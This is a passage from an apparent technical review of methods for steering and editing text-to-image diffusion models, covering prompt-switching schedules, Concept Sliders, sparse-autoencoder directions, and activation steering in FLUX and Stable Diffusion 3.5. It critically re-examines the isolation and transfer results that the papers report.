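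Changing style, weather, season, time of day or colour required an early prompt switch. Age and gender could usually be changed by switching midway through the run, and accessories by switching even later. The need for an early switch to change style agrees with Wu and colleagues' early switching points for brick and Renaissance style, but the result for accessories makes their failures with hats and earrings harder to explain. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, switching at 0.58T still added accessories in 70% of cases, and switching at 0.46T added them in half.

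So accessories do not need an early prompt. Wu and colleagues' optimisation for people began with the prompt active from 0.8T. That may have been early enough to change the face, and the optimiser may not have moved far from that starting point. A later switch might have kept the wearer's identity. The insertion measure can't test this because it records only whether the earrings appear, not whether the wearer is still the same person.

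Removing a concept by switching back to the neutral prompt stopped working considerably sooner than adding one did. This may help explain why Wu and colleagues could not remove people from a street, although the two experiments used different removal setups.

The success rate also measures how often one fixed setting works on different images, which the 2022 experiments did not. Sammani and colleagues used it to choose switching points for editing. For each category of concept, they picked the step with a given average success rate and used it for every image in that context. They tested 88 pairs of prompts with 20 seeds each. They compared their method with others, including null-text inversion combined with Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits through the model's attention maps, and Stable Flow, a 2025 method that edits through selected layers.

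| Method | Similarity to original image | Match to new prompt | Match between image change and prompt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-text inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.867 | 0.222 | 0.098 |
| Stable Flow | 0.832 | 0.215 | 0.063 |
| Switch at 30% success | 0.934 | 0.213 | 0.101 |
| Switch at 50% success | 0.889 | 0.224 | 0.139 |
| Switch at 60% success | 0.863 | 0.229 | 0.153 |
| Switch at 70% success | 0.835 | 0.234 | 0.168 |
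| Switch at 90% success | 0.768 | 0.245 | 0.196 |

All three scores come from CLIP, and higher is better. Sammani and colleagues recommend switching where success is between 50% and 70%, and say that their method beats the other two methods on every measure. The table fully supports this only at 50%. From 60% upwards, null-text inversion preserves the original slightly better.

These averages make the recommended range look better than it is. At a switching point with 50% success, about half of the edited images probably lack the concept. Those images will often be nearly identical to the originals, which raises the average similarity. Moving the switch early enough to succeed in 90% of cases lowers the average similarity from 0.889 to 0.768. Some of that drop occurs because the requested change appears more often, but Sammani and colleagues' pictures also show damage to the original content.

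With a single switching point, doing better on one criterion therefore means doing worse on the other. Switching late leaves the attribute out of many images, but switching earlier to add it more reliably also changes more of the rest of the picture. *Structure-Preserving Zero-Shot Image Editing via Stage-Wise Latent Injection in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows both problems with a related method. An early injection badly warped a clock in the Grand Canyon, and a late one left a cat without convincing tiger markings. Fitting the weights to each image, as Wu and colleagues can do, may reduce the conflict, but the experiment then no longer tests transfer.

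How late an attribute can be added also depends on the context. In Stable Diffusion XL, Sammani and colleagues could add a baby later in a playground than at a bus stop, and medical scrubs later in a hospital than on a street. Since unusual combinations have to be introduced early, a schedule learned on hospital pictures might switch prompts too late for a street scene, even though both show a person and the target attribute is the same. Rewording the neutral prompt made little difference. Wu and colleagues had also found this, although their edits sometimes failed with long, automatically generated captions.

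*Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Olearo, Longari and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to create hybrids of two concepts rather than isolated edits. It compared switching prompts partway through generation with three other ways of merging two prompts. In ratings by 100 people, no method was best throughout, and the results depended on the random seed and on which prompt came first. *When Few Steps Are Enough* (2026) found similar variation in FLUX with an added component that supplies a person's identity. Resemblance to the person peaked at about 4 sampling steps for some subjects and at 6 or 8 for others.

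Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev are rectified-flow models, which learn to move from noise to image along nearly straight paths. Sammani and colleagues found that concepts generally had to be introduced earlier in these newer models than in older ones, and that success dropped more sharply when they were introduced too late. Weights tuned for Stable Diffusion 1.4 would probably take effect at the wrong time in the newer models.

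*Semantic-First* (2026) trains FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 to control a picture's emotion late in a 25-step run, after the content has formed. The best window for this control has to be reassessed whenever the number of steps or the noise schedule changes. The paper adds that the existence of a useful window does not show that content and emotion are independent variables during the run. The same caution applies to Wu and colleagues' separation of person and smile.

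Neutral-first schedules have nonetheless reappeared without anyone prescribing them. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) trains a language model to choose the prompt for each step. The model's instructions recommend starting with substitute objects, as in the dog and bird example, but after training it instead made the prompt gradually more detailed.

The order in which attributes settle is less general. *ATLAS* (2026) switched prompts partway through generation in an autoregressive image model, which generates a picture as a series of increasingly fine grids instead of removing noise. It tested ten pairs of prompts for each property. When the switch came after grid 2, counting from 0, colour and texture were already closer to the old prompt. Object identity still followed the new prompt when the switch came after grid 3, and stopped following it only when the switch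 came after grid 4. In the 2023 diffusion experiment with balls on a street, by contrast, texture settled last.

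## Sliders and prompt-embedding directions in larger text-to-image models

The weights that Wu and colleagues learned control only when a prompt takes effect, and the attribute still comes from the prompt. Other methods store the attribute in a small change to the model's weights or in a vector that joins or replaces the prompt embedding, and a user can keep either one and apply it to any picture.

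### A weight adapter for each attribute

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, took the first route, mainly with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). They leave the model's weights $W_0$ frozen and add a low-rank adapter (LoRA), the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+\alpha BA$$

If $W_0$ is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and the rank is 4, B and A together contain 8,000 numbers, compared with a million in $W_0$. The edit strength α is the slider. It can be changed without retraining, and a negative value reverses the edit.

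To train an age slider, they aim to make images that look old more probable and images that look young less probable. For a neutral prompt c and the opposites $c_+$ and $c_-$, the aim is

$$P^*(X\mid c)\propto P(X\mid c)\left(\frac{P(c_+\mid X)}{P(c_-\mid X)}\right)^{\eta}$$

By Bayes' rule, the ratio depends on $P(X\mid c_+)/P(X\mid c_-)$. A diffusion model's noise estimate is proportional to the gradient of a log-probability, so the aim becomes a target for the noise:

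$$\epsilon^*(x,c,t)=\epsilon(x,c,t)+\eta\left[\epsilon(x,c_+,t)-\epsilon(x,c_-,t)\right]$$

Training adjusts B and A until the adapted network produces this estimate from the neutral prompt alone. *FreeSliders* (2025) uses Concept Sliders as a baseline and trains the adapter only in the attention layers.

The difference between "old person" and "young person" can include gender if the model draws more men for one prompt than for the other. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add the same preservation term p to both prompts and sum over several terms:

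$$\epsilon^*(x,c,t)=\epsilon(x,c,t)+\eta\sum_{p}\left[\epsilon(x,(c_+,p),t)-\epsilon(x,(c_-,p),t)\right]$$

With "male" and "female" as the terms, training compares old men with young men and old women with young women, so most of the gender difference cancels. Like projection in InterFaceGAN, this protects only the attributes that someone listed. Gandikota and colleagues would prefer an automatic way to choose the list.

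The adapter stays off for the first denoising steps, which protects the layout, as late prompt switching does. The weight change is the same for every picture, but the adapter adds αBAh to a layer that receives activations h, so its effect depends on the picture. The same slider setting can therefore work across faces even if no single vector added to the activations would work on every face.

### The sliders' side effects

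Gandikota and colleagues tested the age slider on 2,500 images, with and without its two main components. They measured the change in CLIP score for the target phrase, the perceptual distance from the original image (using LPIPS), and interference, the share of images in which gender or race changed.

| Version of the age slider | Change in CLIP score | LPIPS | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
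| Without preservation terms | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Without the low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The complete slider changes the target attribute most and has the fewest side effects, so a weaker edit doesn't explain its better isolation. This is good evidence that the preservation terms work, but only for one attribute and for the kinds of side effect they target. Even so, gender or race changed in about one image in ten.

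A comparison with Prompt-to-Prompt covers four attributes. For "rusty", the two methods changed the CLIP score by almost the same amount (7.60 for the slider and 7.67 for Prompt-to-Prompt), but the slider altered the picture less (LPIPS of 0.09 versus 0.25). For age, hair and sky, the slider changed the target attribute more and altered the picture less.

Sliders can also learn from pairs of pictures, which helps with attributes that are hard to describe. One trained on pairs with small and large eyes increased eye area by 175%, close to the 184% in the training pairs. A face-parsing network measured the area, so the result doesn't depend on CLIP. Gandikota and colleagues also made training pairs by changing single channels in StyleGAN3, such as one for the distance between the eyes, and trained SDXL sliders on those pairs. The pictures they present show the same changes in SDXL's output.

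The evidence for transfer to new prompts is mostly visual. A "person" slider worked on prompts such as "doctor" and "barista", but the tables don't separate the results by prompt. Example images also show up to 50 sliders applied together. For a slider that repairs hands, raters saw distorted hands in 62% of 150 ordinary SDXL images and in 22% of the images made from the same prompts and noise with the slider on. They judged only the hands, so the study doesn't test isolation.

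Researchers still use the idea. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains an adapter whose sign determines whether the lights in a scene are on or off.

### Directions learned from unlabelled photographs

Training a slider requires a phrase or a set of image pairs for each attribute. *NoiseCLR* (Dalva and Yanardag, 2023) instead learned up to 100 directions at once in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from about 100 unlabelled photographs of one subject, such as faces, and people named the directions afterwards.

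Each direction $d_k$ takes the place of a prompt embedding. Its effect on image n is the change it makes to the noise estimate, compared with the empty prompt ∅:

$$\Delta\epsilon_k^n=\epsilon(x^n,d_k)-\epsilon(x^n,\varnothing)$$

Training rewards a direction for having similar effects on different images and penalises different directions for having similar effects on the same image. The reward is close to the transfer criterion. The penalty makes the directions distinct, but it doesn't ensure isolation. One direction might age a face and add glasses while another ages it and removes glasses. If ageing and glasses have equally large, perpendicular effects on the noise, the effects of these two mixed directions are also perpendicular, so the penalty is the same as for one direction that changes only age and another that changes only glasses.

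Dalva and Yanardag scored five of the edits with CLIP. For each edit, the table compares the change in the target attribute's probability with the changes in the other four, in percentage points. The averages were calculated from the published scores, using the absolute size of each side effect.

| Edit | Intended change | Average side effect | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | +29.8 | 8.6 | Asian, +16.1 |
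| Asian | +27.5 | 3.4 | Indian, −10.5 |
| Moustache | +48.9 | 6.5 | Child, −13.2 |
| Child | +32.8 | 16.5 | Indian, −37.7 |
| Lipstick | +11.0 | 5.1 | Indian, −8.9 |

Over all five edits, the side effects are 27% as large as the intended changes, but the child edit failed, changing the "Indian" score more than the "child" score. Dalva and Yanardag attribute this to biases in Stable Diffusion, though CLIP may be partly responsible. The "Indian" score fell by 37.7 points, so CLIP must have given the unedited faces an average probability of at least 37.7% of being Indian, which would be surprisingly high for an ordinary collection of faces.

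Their more distinctive test of isolation applies several directions at once by adding their effects on the noise. In the pictures, one edit turns a car into a sports car while another changes the apparent gender of a person in the same image, without a mask to separate the edits. Combining edits is a demanding test because side effects accumulate, but these are selected examples, with no reported success rate. Pictures also show face directions learned from photographs working on paintings.

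Fifty people rated NoiseCLR 3.05 out of 5 for disentanglement, compared with 2.73 for the best of four other methods. NoiseCLR also had slightly lower LPIPS than Concept Sliders on four edits, for example 0.18 against 0.21 for age. But the edits were not matched for how much they changed the target attribute, so NoiseCLR's lower LPIPS could be due to weaker edits.

### Many attributes from one sparse autoencoder

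A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds its input from a small number of active units. For an embedding x, it computes

$$z=\operatorname{TopK}\left(\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x-b)+b_{enc})\right),\qquad \hat x=W_{dec}\,z+b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction, and z gives the amount of each direction in the input. Because only a few directions can be active at a time, training favours directions that recur in many inputs. Ideally each direction stands for a single attribute, but attributes that always occur together can share one.

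Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models*, trained one such network on embeddings from SDXL's text encoders. The training set has 52,000 prompts covering 52 facial attributes. The network has 32,768 units, of which 128 can be active at once. To edit an attribute, Ye and colleagues pass its name through the network to get a code $z_A$, then change the prompt embedding to

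$$x'=x+\lambda W_{dec}\,z_A$$

They compared this with adding the attribute's ordinary embedding, $\lambda x_A$. The average identity score, from a face-recognition network, was 0.698 with the autoencoder and 0.502 without it (higher is better). They credit the sparse code with separating the attribute from unrelated information. But in their equations $W_{dec}z_A$ equals $\hat x_A-b$, so a perfect autoencoder would just add $x_A-b$. Some of the gain may come from subtracting the constant $b$, which can act as an average embedding. Adding $x_A$ minus the average prompt embedding would test this without an autoencoder.

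The main comparison includes Concept Sliders and AttributeControl, a 2025 method that learns a separate prompt-embedding direction for each attribute. The first number in each cell is the average of three ratings out of 5, for the requested change, identity and realism, from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. The second is the identity score.

| Edit | Concept Sliders | AttributeControl | All-in-One Slider |
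|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3.79 / 0.43 | 4.04 / 0.60 | 4.05 / 0.72 |
| Smile | 4.14 / 0.50 | 4.40 / 0.70 | 4.26 / 0.64 |
| Makeup | 4.54 / 0.65 | 4.27 / 0.60 | 4.29 / 0.74 |
| Old and smile | 4.15 / 0.50 | 3.67 / 0.38 | 4.21 / 0.69 |
| Old and makeup | 3.80 / 0.52 | 4.06 / 0.63 | 4.43 / 0.63 |
| Smile and makeup | 4.06 / 0.48 | 4.25 / 0.51 | 4.30 / 0.64 |

The All-in-One Slider preserves identity better than Concept Sliders in every row. Its Qwen rating is lower for makeup alone but higher for all three combinations, which suggests that its edits interfere less with one another.

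The Qwen ratings are a weak measure of the requested change. An unedited picture could get 1 for the change and 5 for each of the other two ratings, an average of 3.67, and most of the scale in use lies above that score. The samples also seem small. Every rating in the table is a multiple of 1/306, as it would be if each of 102 images received three ratings. If so, the lead over AttributeControl for "old" is three points summed over all 306 ratings.

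Edit strength is a bigger problem for the identity scores. When Ye and colleagues tracked facial landmarks, Concept Sliders moved them the most and AttributeControl the least. Concept Sliders may therefore lose more of the person's identity partly because its edits are stronger. Some combined edits also preserve identity better than one of their parts. Concept Sliders scores 0.43 for "old" but 0.50 for "old and smile", which suggests that the ageing is weaker in the combined edit.

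Ye and colleagues used SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, to edit real photographs that they had first inverted with ReNoise. They present the results only as pictures of a smile edit and an ageing edit, in which their method keeps eyeglasses and face shape better than AttributeControl does.

Some of the pictures also use prompts much more detailed than the training templates, such as one for a Thai man with layered hair in a warm-toned studio. The paper doesn't specify which prompts it used for the scores, so only the pictures show that the edits transfer to such detailed prompts. Other pictures show edits towards races and celebrities, which Ye and colleagues describe as unseen attributes. The celebrities are the better test of this, because the training prompts already contained descriptions such as "black", "asian" and "arab".

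### Directions for a single word

In a picture of two people, adding a smile direction to the embedding of the whole prompt may make both smile. Ye and colleagues addressed this with further training on 4,000 pairs of sentences. *ELROND* (Skierś, Trzciński and Deja, 2026) instead finds directions for the embedding of one word, such as "dog", without labels.

They generate 10,000 images from a prompt like "A picture of a dog". The prompt is always the same, so its embedding doesn't vary and there is nothing to decompose. They create the variation by asking how the word's embedding would have to change to turn one dog into another. For a pair of images i and j, they add noise to image i, let the model estimate the clean version $\hat z_0$, and measure its distance from image j:

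$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\hat z_0(z_t^{(i)},t,c)-z_0^{(j)}\rVert_2^2,\qquad g_{ij}=\nabla_{e_{word}}\mathcal{L}$$

The gradient $g_{ij}$ shows how the distance responds to each of the 2,048 numbers in the word's embedding. The February 2026 version of the paper uses 30,000 such gradients per concept, taken at the highest noise level, where the model depends most on the text. Either PCA or a sparse autoencoder then splits them into directions $d$, and an edit adds $\lambda d$ only to that word's embedding.

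Adding these directions changed the picture by 0.22 to 0.29 on DreamSim, a perceptual distance, while random directions of the same length changed it by 0.07 to 0.10. Like the random-direction control in h-space, this one doesn't test isolation.

Skierś and colleagues tested the method on a small diffusion model trained on coloured circles that vary in six known ways: three colour values, size and two coordinates. The method recovered an eight-dimensional subspace containing almost all of the six true directions. Moving along the two extra dimensions changed the image six to nine times as much as moving in random directions, so they conclude that the model had learned to respond to those dimensions too. The result supports the method's ability to find the right subspace, but it does not show that each axis controls one attribute, because axes that mixed size with colour would span the same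 subspace.

In the larger models, the subspaces from two separate sets of images overlapped by 93% in ten comparisons, so they don't depend much on particular pictures. But the number of directions depends on the method. For "dog", PCA found 65 directions, while the autoencoder had 1,601 active units. For "monster", enlarging the autoencoder from 2,048 to 65,536 units raised the number of active ones from 1,497 to 9,228. Those 9,228 units can't all be independent attributes, because the embedding has only 2,048 dimensions.

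### Several subjects in one prompt

Skierś and colleagues applied their directions to longer prompts, including "A picture of a cat and a dog" and "A picture of a monster and a car". They edited both words at once, but left the first 5 of 50 denoising steps unedited to protect the layout. In the pictures, each subject changes separately, and they claim limited interference between the two.

This tests transfer as well as isolation, since the directions came from prompts with only one subject. But the evidence is again pictures, and the paper also shows failures in which a direction added to one word at high edit strength changed the other subject too. Skierś and colleagues explain that a word's embedding often depends on the words around it. "Limited interference" therefore fairly describes moderate edits in the chosen examples, but nobody has measured how often it holds.

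The check on FLUX.1 Schnell also consists of pictures, which show directions for car styles, dog breeds and poses such as a dog lying down. The user study didn't test for side effects either, because its forty participants compared sets of images for quality, diversity and originality and were told to ignore the background.

### Straight prompt paths in CLIP's space

SliderSpace, an earlier method for finding directions without labels, applies PCA to the CLIP embeddings of generated images. Skierś and colleagues tested whether CLIP's space is suitable for this. They moved the prompt embedding of SDXL in a straight line from one concept to another, for example from "person" to "old person":

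$$c_t=(1-t)\,c_{start}+t\,c_{end}$$

They kept the starting noise fixed, generated an image at each point, and converted the images into CLIP embeddings. Across 700 such paths, the straight-line distance from start to finish in CLIP space averaged 17% of the path's length. The cosine between successive steps averaged −0.47, whereas a straight path would give 1. In the example shown, the subject still ages smoothly from image to image.

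Skierś and colleagues conclude that a straight path in the prompt embedding is strongly curved in CLIP's space, but the numbers fit random jitter better. Successive small steps along a smooth curve point in nearly the same direction, so their cosine should be close to 1. A cosine of −0.47 means that each step turns about 118 degrees from the last, partly undoing it. If the CLIP embeddings follow a straight line but each has a large independent error, the expected cosine is close to −0.5. The starting noise is fixed, so any such jitter would have to come from CLIP's response to small incidental changes in the picture.

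Either explanation is a reason to be cautious about using CLIP to evaluate directions. Equal steps in edit strength may not produce equal steps in CLIP's space, and two directions at right angles there may not be separate controls in the image model. The directional CLIP loss for a single picture is especially vulnerable to these problems because it depends on the angle of one measured change. The result doesn't invalidate every CLIP score, though, because similarity to the phrase "old person" can rise steadily along a path that isn't straight in CLIP's space.

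Gandikota and colleagues average the change in CLIP score over thousands of images, which would remove most independent jitter but not curvature common to all of them. To see how much curvature remains, one could repeat each of the 700 paths with many starting noises and average the embeddings at each point before measuring the path.

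## Steering the internal activations of diffusion transformers

Most of the slider experiments used Stable Diffusion XL, whose denoising network is a U-Net. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a diffusion transformer. The transformer divides the compressed noisy picture into small patches and represents each patch as a token, which is a list of numbers. The tokens pass through a stack of blocks, and in each block an operation called attention lets every token use information from the others. The words of the prompt also enter as tokens. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 512 × 512 picture becomes 1,024 tokens of 1,536 numbers each, and these dimensions stay the same through all 24 blocks.

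Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, describe how FLUX.1 arranges this. In its 19 "double-stream" blocks, text tokens and image tokens stay in separate arrays but exchange information through attention. Each block computes an update R for each array and adds it to what was there before:

$$X_{img}^{\ell+1}=X_{img}^{\ell}+R_{img}^{\ell},\qquad X_{txt}^{\ell+1}=X_{txt}^{\ell}+R_{txt}^{\ell}$$

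In its "single-stream" blocks, FLUX.1 joins the two arrays and processes them with shared weights. Every block also receives a short summary of the whole prompt, combined with the number of the denoising step.

Methods developed for h-space do not carry over directly to diffusion transformers, because h-space is the U-Net's narrowest point and transformers have no equivalent. Someone editing a transformer's activations must choose which of dozens of equally large arrays to change, and whether to change the text tokens, the image tokens or only some of them. Konovalova and colleagues similarly note that methods that steer a U-Net's cross-attention layers, which pass information from the prompt to the image, do not carry over directly to FLUX.1, because it has no such layers.

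However, the transformer has one advantage over a U-Net, whose skip connections carry information around the bottleneck. Those connections are why swapping bottleneck activations left the old background in place. In FLUX.1, later blocks receive only the token arrays, the prompt summary and the step number.

*FluxSpace* (Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag, 2024) was an early attempt to edit pictures through the representations in these blocks. A user requests an edit with a keyword, such as "truck" to turn a car into a truck. *FluxSpace* shows edits to people, animals, cars and a street scene, and claims that they are disentangled without needing a hand-drawn mask to protect the rest of the picture. Three papers from 2026 test such claims in different ways.

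All of these methods require reading and overwriting activations between a model's blocks, and some also require sending gradients back through the network. Outsiders can do this with FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose weights are public, but not with a model that a company offers only through a website.

### One vector from pairs of prompts

SHIFT is mainly a method for removing a concept from a model's output. Konovalova and colleagues write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", and run both from the same noise. They use 20 pairs for an object or style. After each double-stream block, they subtract the neutral prompt's text activations from the other prompt's, average the differences over the pairs, and scale the result for each token to length 1. To remove the concept, they subtract this vector from the text activations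 of a new prompt:

$$\tilde X_j = X_j-\alpha v_j$$

Here j is the position of the token in the prompt and α is the edit strength. Adding the vector instead introduces the concept. The same method also steers the prompt summary.

SHIFT changes each block's output instead of its update because the update contains only part of the difference between the two prompts. Suppose that the cyberpunk prompt's activations enter a block 2 units further along some direction than the neutral prompt's, and that the block adds 1 more unit. Copying the difference in the update reproduces only 1 of the 3 units, while copying the difference in the output reproduces all 3. This argument is exact only for a single block and an unscaled vector, whereas SHIFT steers all 19 blocks with scaled vectors. Better evidence comes from experiments in which Konovalova and colleagues removed the cartoon dog Snoopy from the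 output of FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of the model. Steering the attention output and steering the block output worked about equally well, but steering the block output changed pictures of five other subjects less.

SHIFT takes the vector from the first denoising step and reuses it at every later step. On FLUX.1 Schnell, which takes four steps, the reused vector worked as well as a separate vector for each step. Both lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.0 to 18.7.

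Konovalova and colleagues call this temporal invariance, but their measurements support a weaker conclusion. The separately computed vectors point in increasingly different directions from the first one. Steering the blocks at only the last two steps left the score at 26.5, the same as steering the prompt summary alone, so changing the blocks at those steps added nothing. The first-step vector therefore works throughout largely because the text activations hardly affect the picture by the time the vector is out of date, as Konovalova and colleagues also explain in their appendix.

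### What SHIFT preserves

The main preservation test steers the model to remove Snoopy and then prompts it for other subjects, using 80 prompts with nine random seeds each. SHIFT normally adjusts the steering strength to each prompt, using a gate that compares the prompt with the concept and a classifier that detects the concept in the activations. The table shows results for this version and for one without the gate. FID here compares the steered images with the model's unsteered ones, not with real photographs.

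| Subject of the prompt | Original CLIP score | CLIP score, gated | FID, gated | CLIP score, ungated | FID, ungated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy (to be removed) | 28.01 | 14.38 | 281 | 16.70 | 168 |
| Mickey | 26.72 | 25.46 | 72 | 25.84 | 62 |
| SpongeBob | 27.94 | 27.34 | 75 | 27.76 | 53 |
| Pikachu | 27.15 | 27.00 | 54 | 26.90 | 46 |
| Dog | 24.62 | 24.36 | 65 | 24.44 | 41 |
| Legislator | 21.89 | 21.28 | 57 | 20.65 | 50 |

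With the gate, Snoopy's score falls by 13.6 points and no other subject's score falls by more than 1.3. The gate can't fully explain this selectivity, since the ungated version has a similar ratio of intended to unintended change. The effect is even more selective on Stable Diffusion 3.5, with vectors computed for that model. Snoopy's score falls from 29.19 to 18.80, and the others change by no more than 0.1.

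The CLIP scores show that a prompt for Mickey still produces Mickey, but they don't measure whether the picture stays the same. The FID values suggest that on FLUX.1 it often changes. A low FID is useful only if the method also removes the target. On FLUX.1-dev, the full version of the model, a rival method called ESD kept the FID for the other five subjects below 10 but barely removed Snoopy, whose CLIP score fell only from 27.43 to 26.77.

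These prompts test whether removing one subject damages pictures of another. SHIFT does much worse on the isolation criterion, which concerns the rest of the same picture. Konovalova and colleagues removed glasses, hats and smiles from people, located the target automatically, and measured how much the rest of the image changed. Two annotators judged whether the target was still there, without knowing which images had been steered. The figures are averages over the three attributes.

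| Edit strength | Images that still show the target | LPIPS outside the target region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 0 |
| 10 | 79.5% | 0.273 |
| 20 | 72.1% | 0.424 |
| 30 | 49.1% | 0.535 |

At the lowest strength, the edit removes few of the targets but alters the surroundings considerably. For comparison, Gandikota and colleagues' age slider changed the whole picture by an LPIPS of 0.06, although on a different model and attribute. Konovalova and colleagues say SHIFT may alter pose, composition and background, and they do not claim precise local edits. The gate needs an upper limit, because without one an edit meant to remove nudity can remove the whole person.

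SHIFT's vectors for related concepts point in similar directions. It treats six categories of harmful content, including hate and violence, as separate controls, but the cosine similarity between any two of their vectors is between 0.81 and 0.96. Subtracting any of these vectors therefore changes the activations in much the same way, which suits a safety filter but not an editor who wants to remove only violence.

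The evidence on transfer is stronger. None of the test prompts were among the pairs used to compute the vectors. The Snoopy vector also worked on prompts that never name him. For "the Peanuts dog", the score fell from 25.43 to 16.68.

The vectors also transfer between models. FLUX.1 Schnell is a distilled model, trained to imitate a slower one in fewer steps. Konovalova and colleagues computed a nudity vector on Schnell and applied it to FLUX.1-dev, which they ran for 28 steps. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a detector found 605 instances of exposed body parts in the unsteered output, 152 with FLUX.1-dev's own vector and 156 with Schnell's. The two vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.25 for a vector for a different concept.

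### One feature inside a masked region

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test much finer edits, such as turning a dress red or a table wooden. Their directions come from sparse autoencoders trained on the image tokens of two one-step distilled models, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. For each feature, they take the 64 image patches that activate it most strongly and average the patches' embeddings from SigLIP 2, an image-and-text model similar to CLIP. They then choose the feature whose average best matches the requested phrase.

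This direct search can return a feature for dresses when the request is "red dress". A contrastive search avoids the problem by subtracting the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" before looking for a match.

A feature can be found only if the autoencoder has learned it and uses it, and good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that. One autoencoder for Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97% of the variance in its input while using only 1.5% of its features. The autoencoders with the fewest searchable features gave the weakest edits.

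To make the edit, a segmentation network marks the target object in the original picture, and the method changes only the tokens in that region:

$$h'_p=h_p+M_p\,\rho\,R\,u$$

M_p is 1 for tokens inside the region and 0 elsewhere, u is the unit vector in the feature's direction, ρ is the edit strength, and R is the typical size of the activations at that block and step. The prompt and the starting noise stay the same.

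The benchmark has 100 target concepts in five categories: colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance, and local state or geometry. Each concept has ten prompts, which gives 1,000 cases, and each case runs with three random seeds. Some prompts don't specify the attribute, and others contradict the target, for example by asking for a blue dress when the edit has to make it red. The choice of feature depends on the words of the request, not on the picture, so the direction stays fixed across edit strengths and seeds.

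Xu and colleagues compare their single features with two references that use more information. "Oracle Prompt" generates a new picture from a prompt that includes the target. "Oracle Dense" subtracts the original picture's activations from the new picture's and uses the difference as a direction inside the same mask. The table gives the gain in SigLIP 2 similarity to the target phrase inside the region, multiplied by 1,000, followed by the LPIPS outside it. The single-feature rows use the autoencoder design that had the highest gain in five of the six combinations of model and search method.

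| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle Prompt | 37.9 / 0.393 | 36.4 / 0.290 | 39.3 / 0.421 |
| Oracle Dense | 38.8 / 0.147 | 29.0 / 0.060 | 34.8 / 0.219 |
| One feature, direct search | 26.2 / 0.164 | 21.5 / 0.056 | 23.1 / 0.224 |
| One feature, contrastive search | 33.4 / 0.166 | 21.7 / 0.052 | 30.0 / 0.242 |

With contrastive search, one feature achieves 86% of Oracle Dense's gain on SANA-Sprint and 75% on Nitro-1-PixArt. This is a good result for a method that never sees the target picture, but it is somewhat inflated because SigLIP 2 both selects the feature and scores the edit. Xu and colleagues also report each case and seed at the edit strength with the highest gain. Picking the best of several noisy scores would produce a positive average even for a useless direction, and the table has no random direction for comparison.

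Choosing the strength separately for each case also means that the benchmark only partly tests transfer. It shows that one direction can work for different seeds, but not that the same strength can. The main table doesn't separate prompts that contradict the target from those that don't specify it, so readers can't tell how much harder the contradictory ones are.

Xu and colleagues reused SANA-Sprint's autoencoders, without retraining, on SANA, the slower model that SANA-Sprint was trained to imitate. The best feature again achieved 86% of Oracle Dense's gain. Changes outside the region were larger than in SANA-Sprint, but those from Oracle Dense grew by about the same proportion, so the reused features probably did not cause the increase. The researchers had no comparable test for Nitro-1-PixArt's teacher.

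### Whether the mask guarantees isolation

The LPIPS values show that the mask does not guarantee isolation, even though the method adds nothing to tokens outside the dress. The autoencoders used for steering work on a middle layer, and attention in later layers can carry the change from the altered tokens to the background. In the teacher, which takes several steps, each step also passes its altered picture to the next.

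The mask still helps, which makes the scores hard to interpret. On SANA-Sprint, Oracle Prompt and Oracle Dense have nearly the same gain, but the masked method changes the surroundings less than half as much. A low LPIPS outside the region may therefore come from the mask rather than the feature. Applying the same feature to every token would show how much the mask and the feature each contribute, but the benchmark's main table doesn't include this comparison.

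The scores also miss side effects inside the mask. If the "red" feature gives the dress long sleeves or turns it to silk, the similarity to "red dress" may stay high and the LPIPS outside the mask won't change. For edits to colour and material, these side effects matter most.

Too high an edit strength can also cause avoidable damage outside the region. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, doubling the strength did not increase the gain but nearly doubled the change outside the region. A rule that picks the strength with the highest gain does not account for that change.

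### Success under a cap on perceptual change

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, set a limit on that drawback before comparing methods. They trained a language model, the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO), to answer questions about the finished picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through generation. At step 6 of 28, DAO answered questions about details the prompt didn't specify more accurately than a vision-language model shown a preview decoded at the same step.

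To steer the model, a low-rank adapter is trained until the model's activations lead DAO to answer a question such as "What medium is the image made in?" with "Pencil" instead of "Photography". Training also penalises changes in DAO's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is. The edit therefore changes the model's weights, as in Concept Sliders, rather than adding a vector to its activations. The comparison includes Concept Sliders and an adapter trained in the same way, except that the vision-language model answers the questions from the preview.

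Each attribute has 32 held-out prompts that do not mention it. For every edit strength γ, Yamamoto and colleagues generate each picture with and without the adapter, from the same noise, and measure the distance between the two with DreamSim. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, judges whether the attribute is present. The score for a cap τ is the highest success rate at any tested strength that stays within the cap on average:

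$$S(\tau)=\max_{\gamma:\;\bar d(\gamma)\le\tau}\;\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}s_i(\gamma)$$

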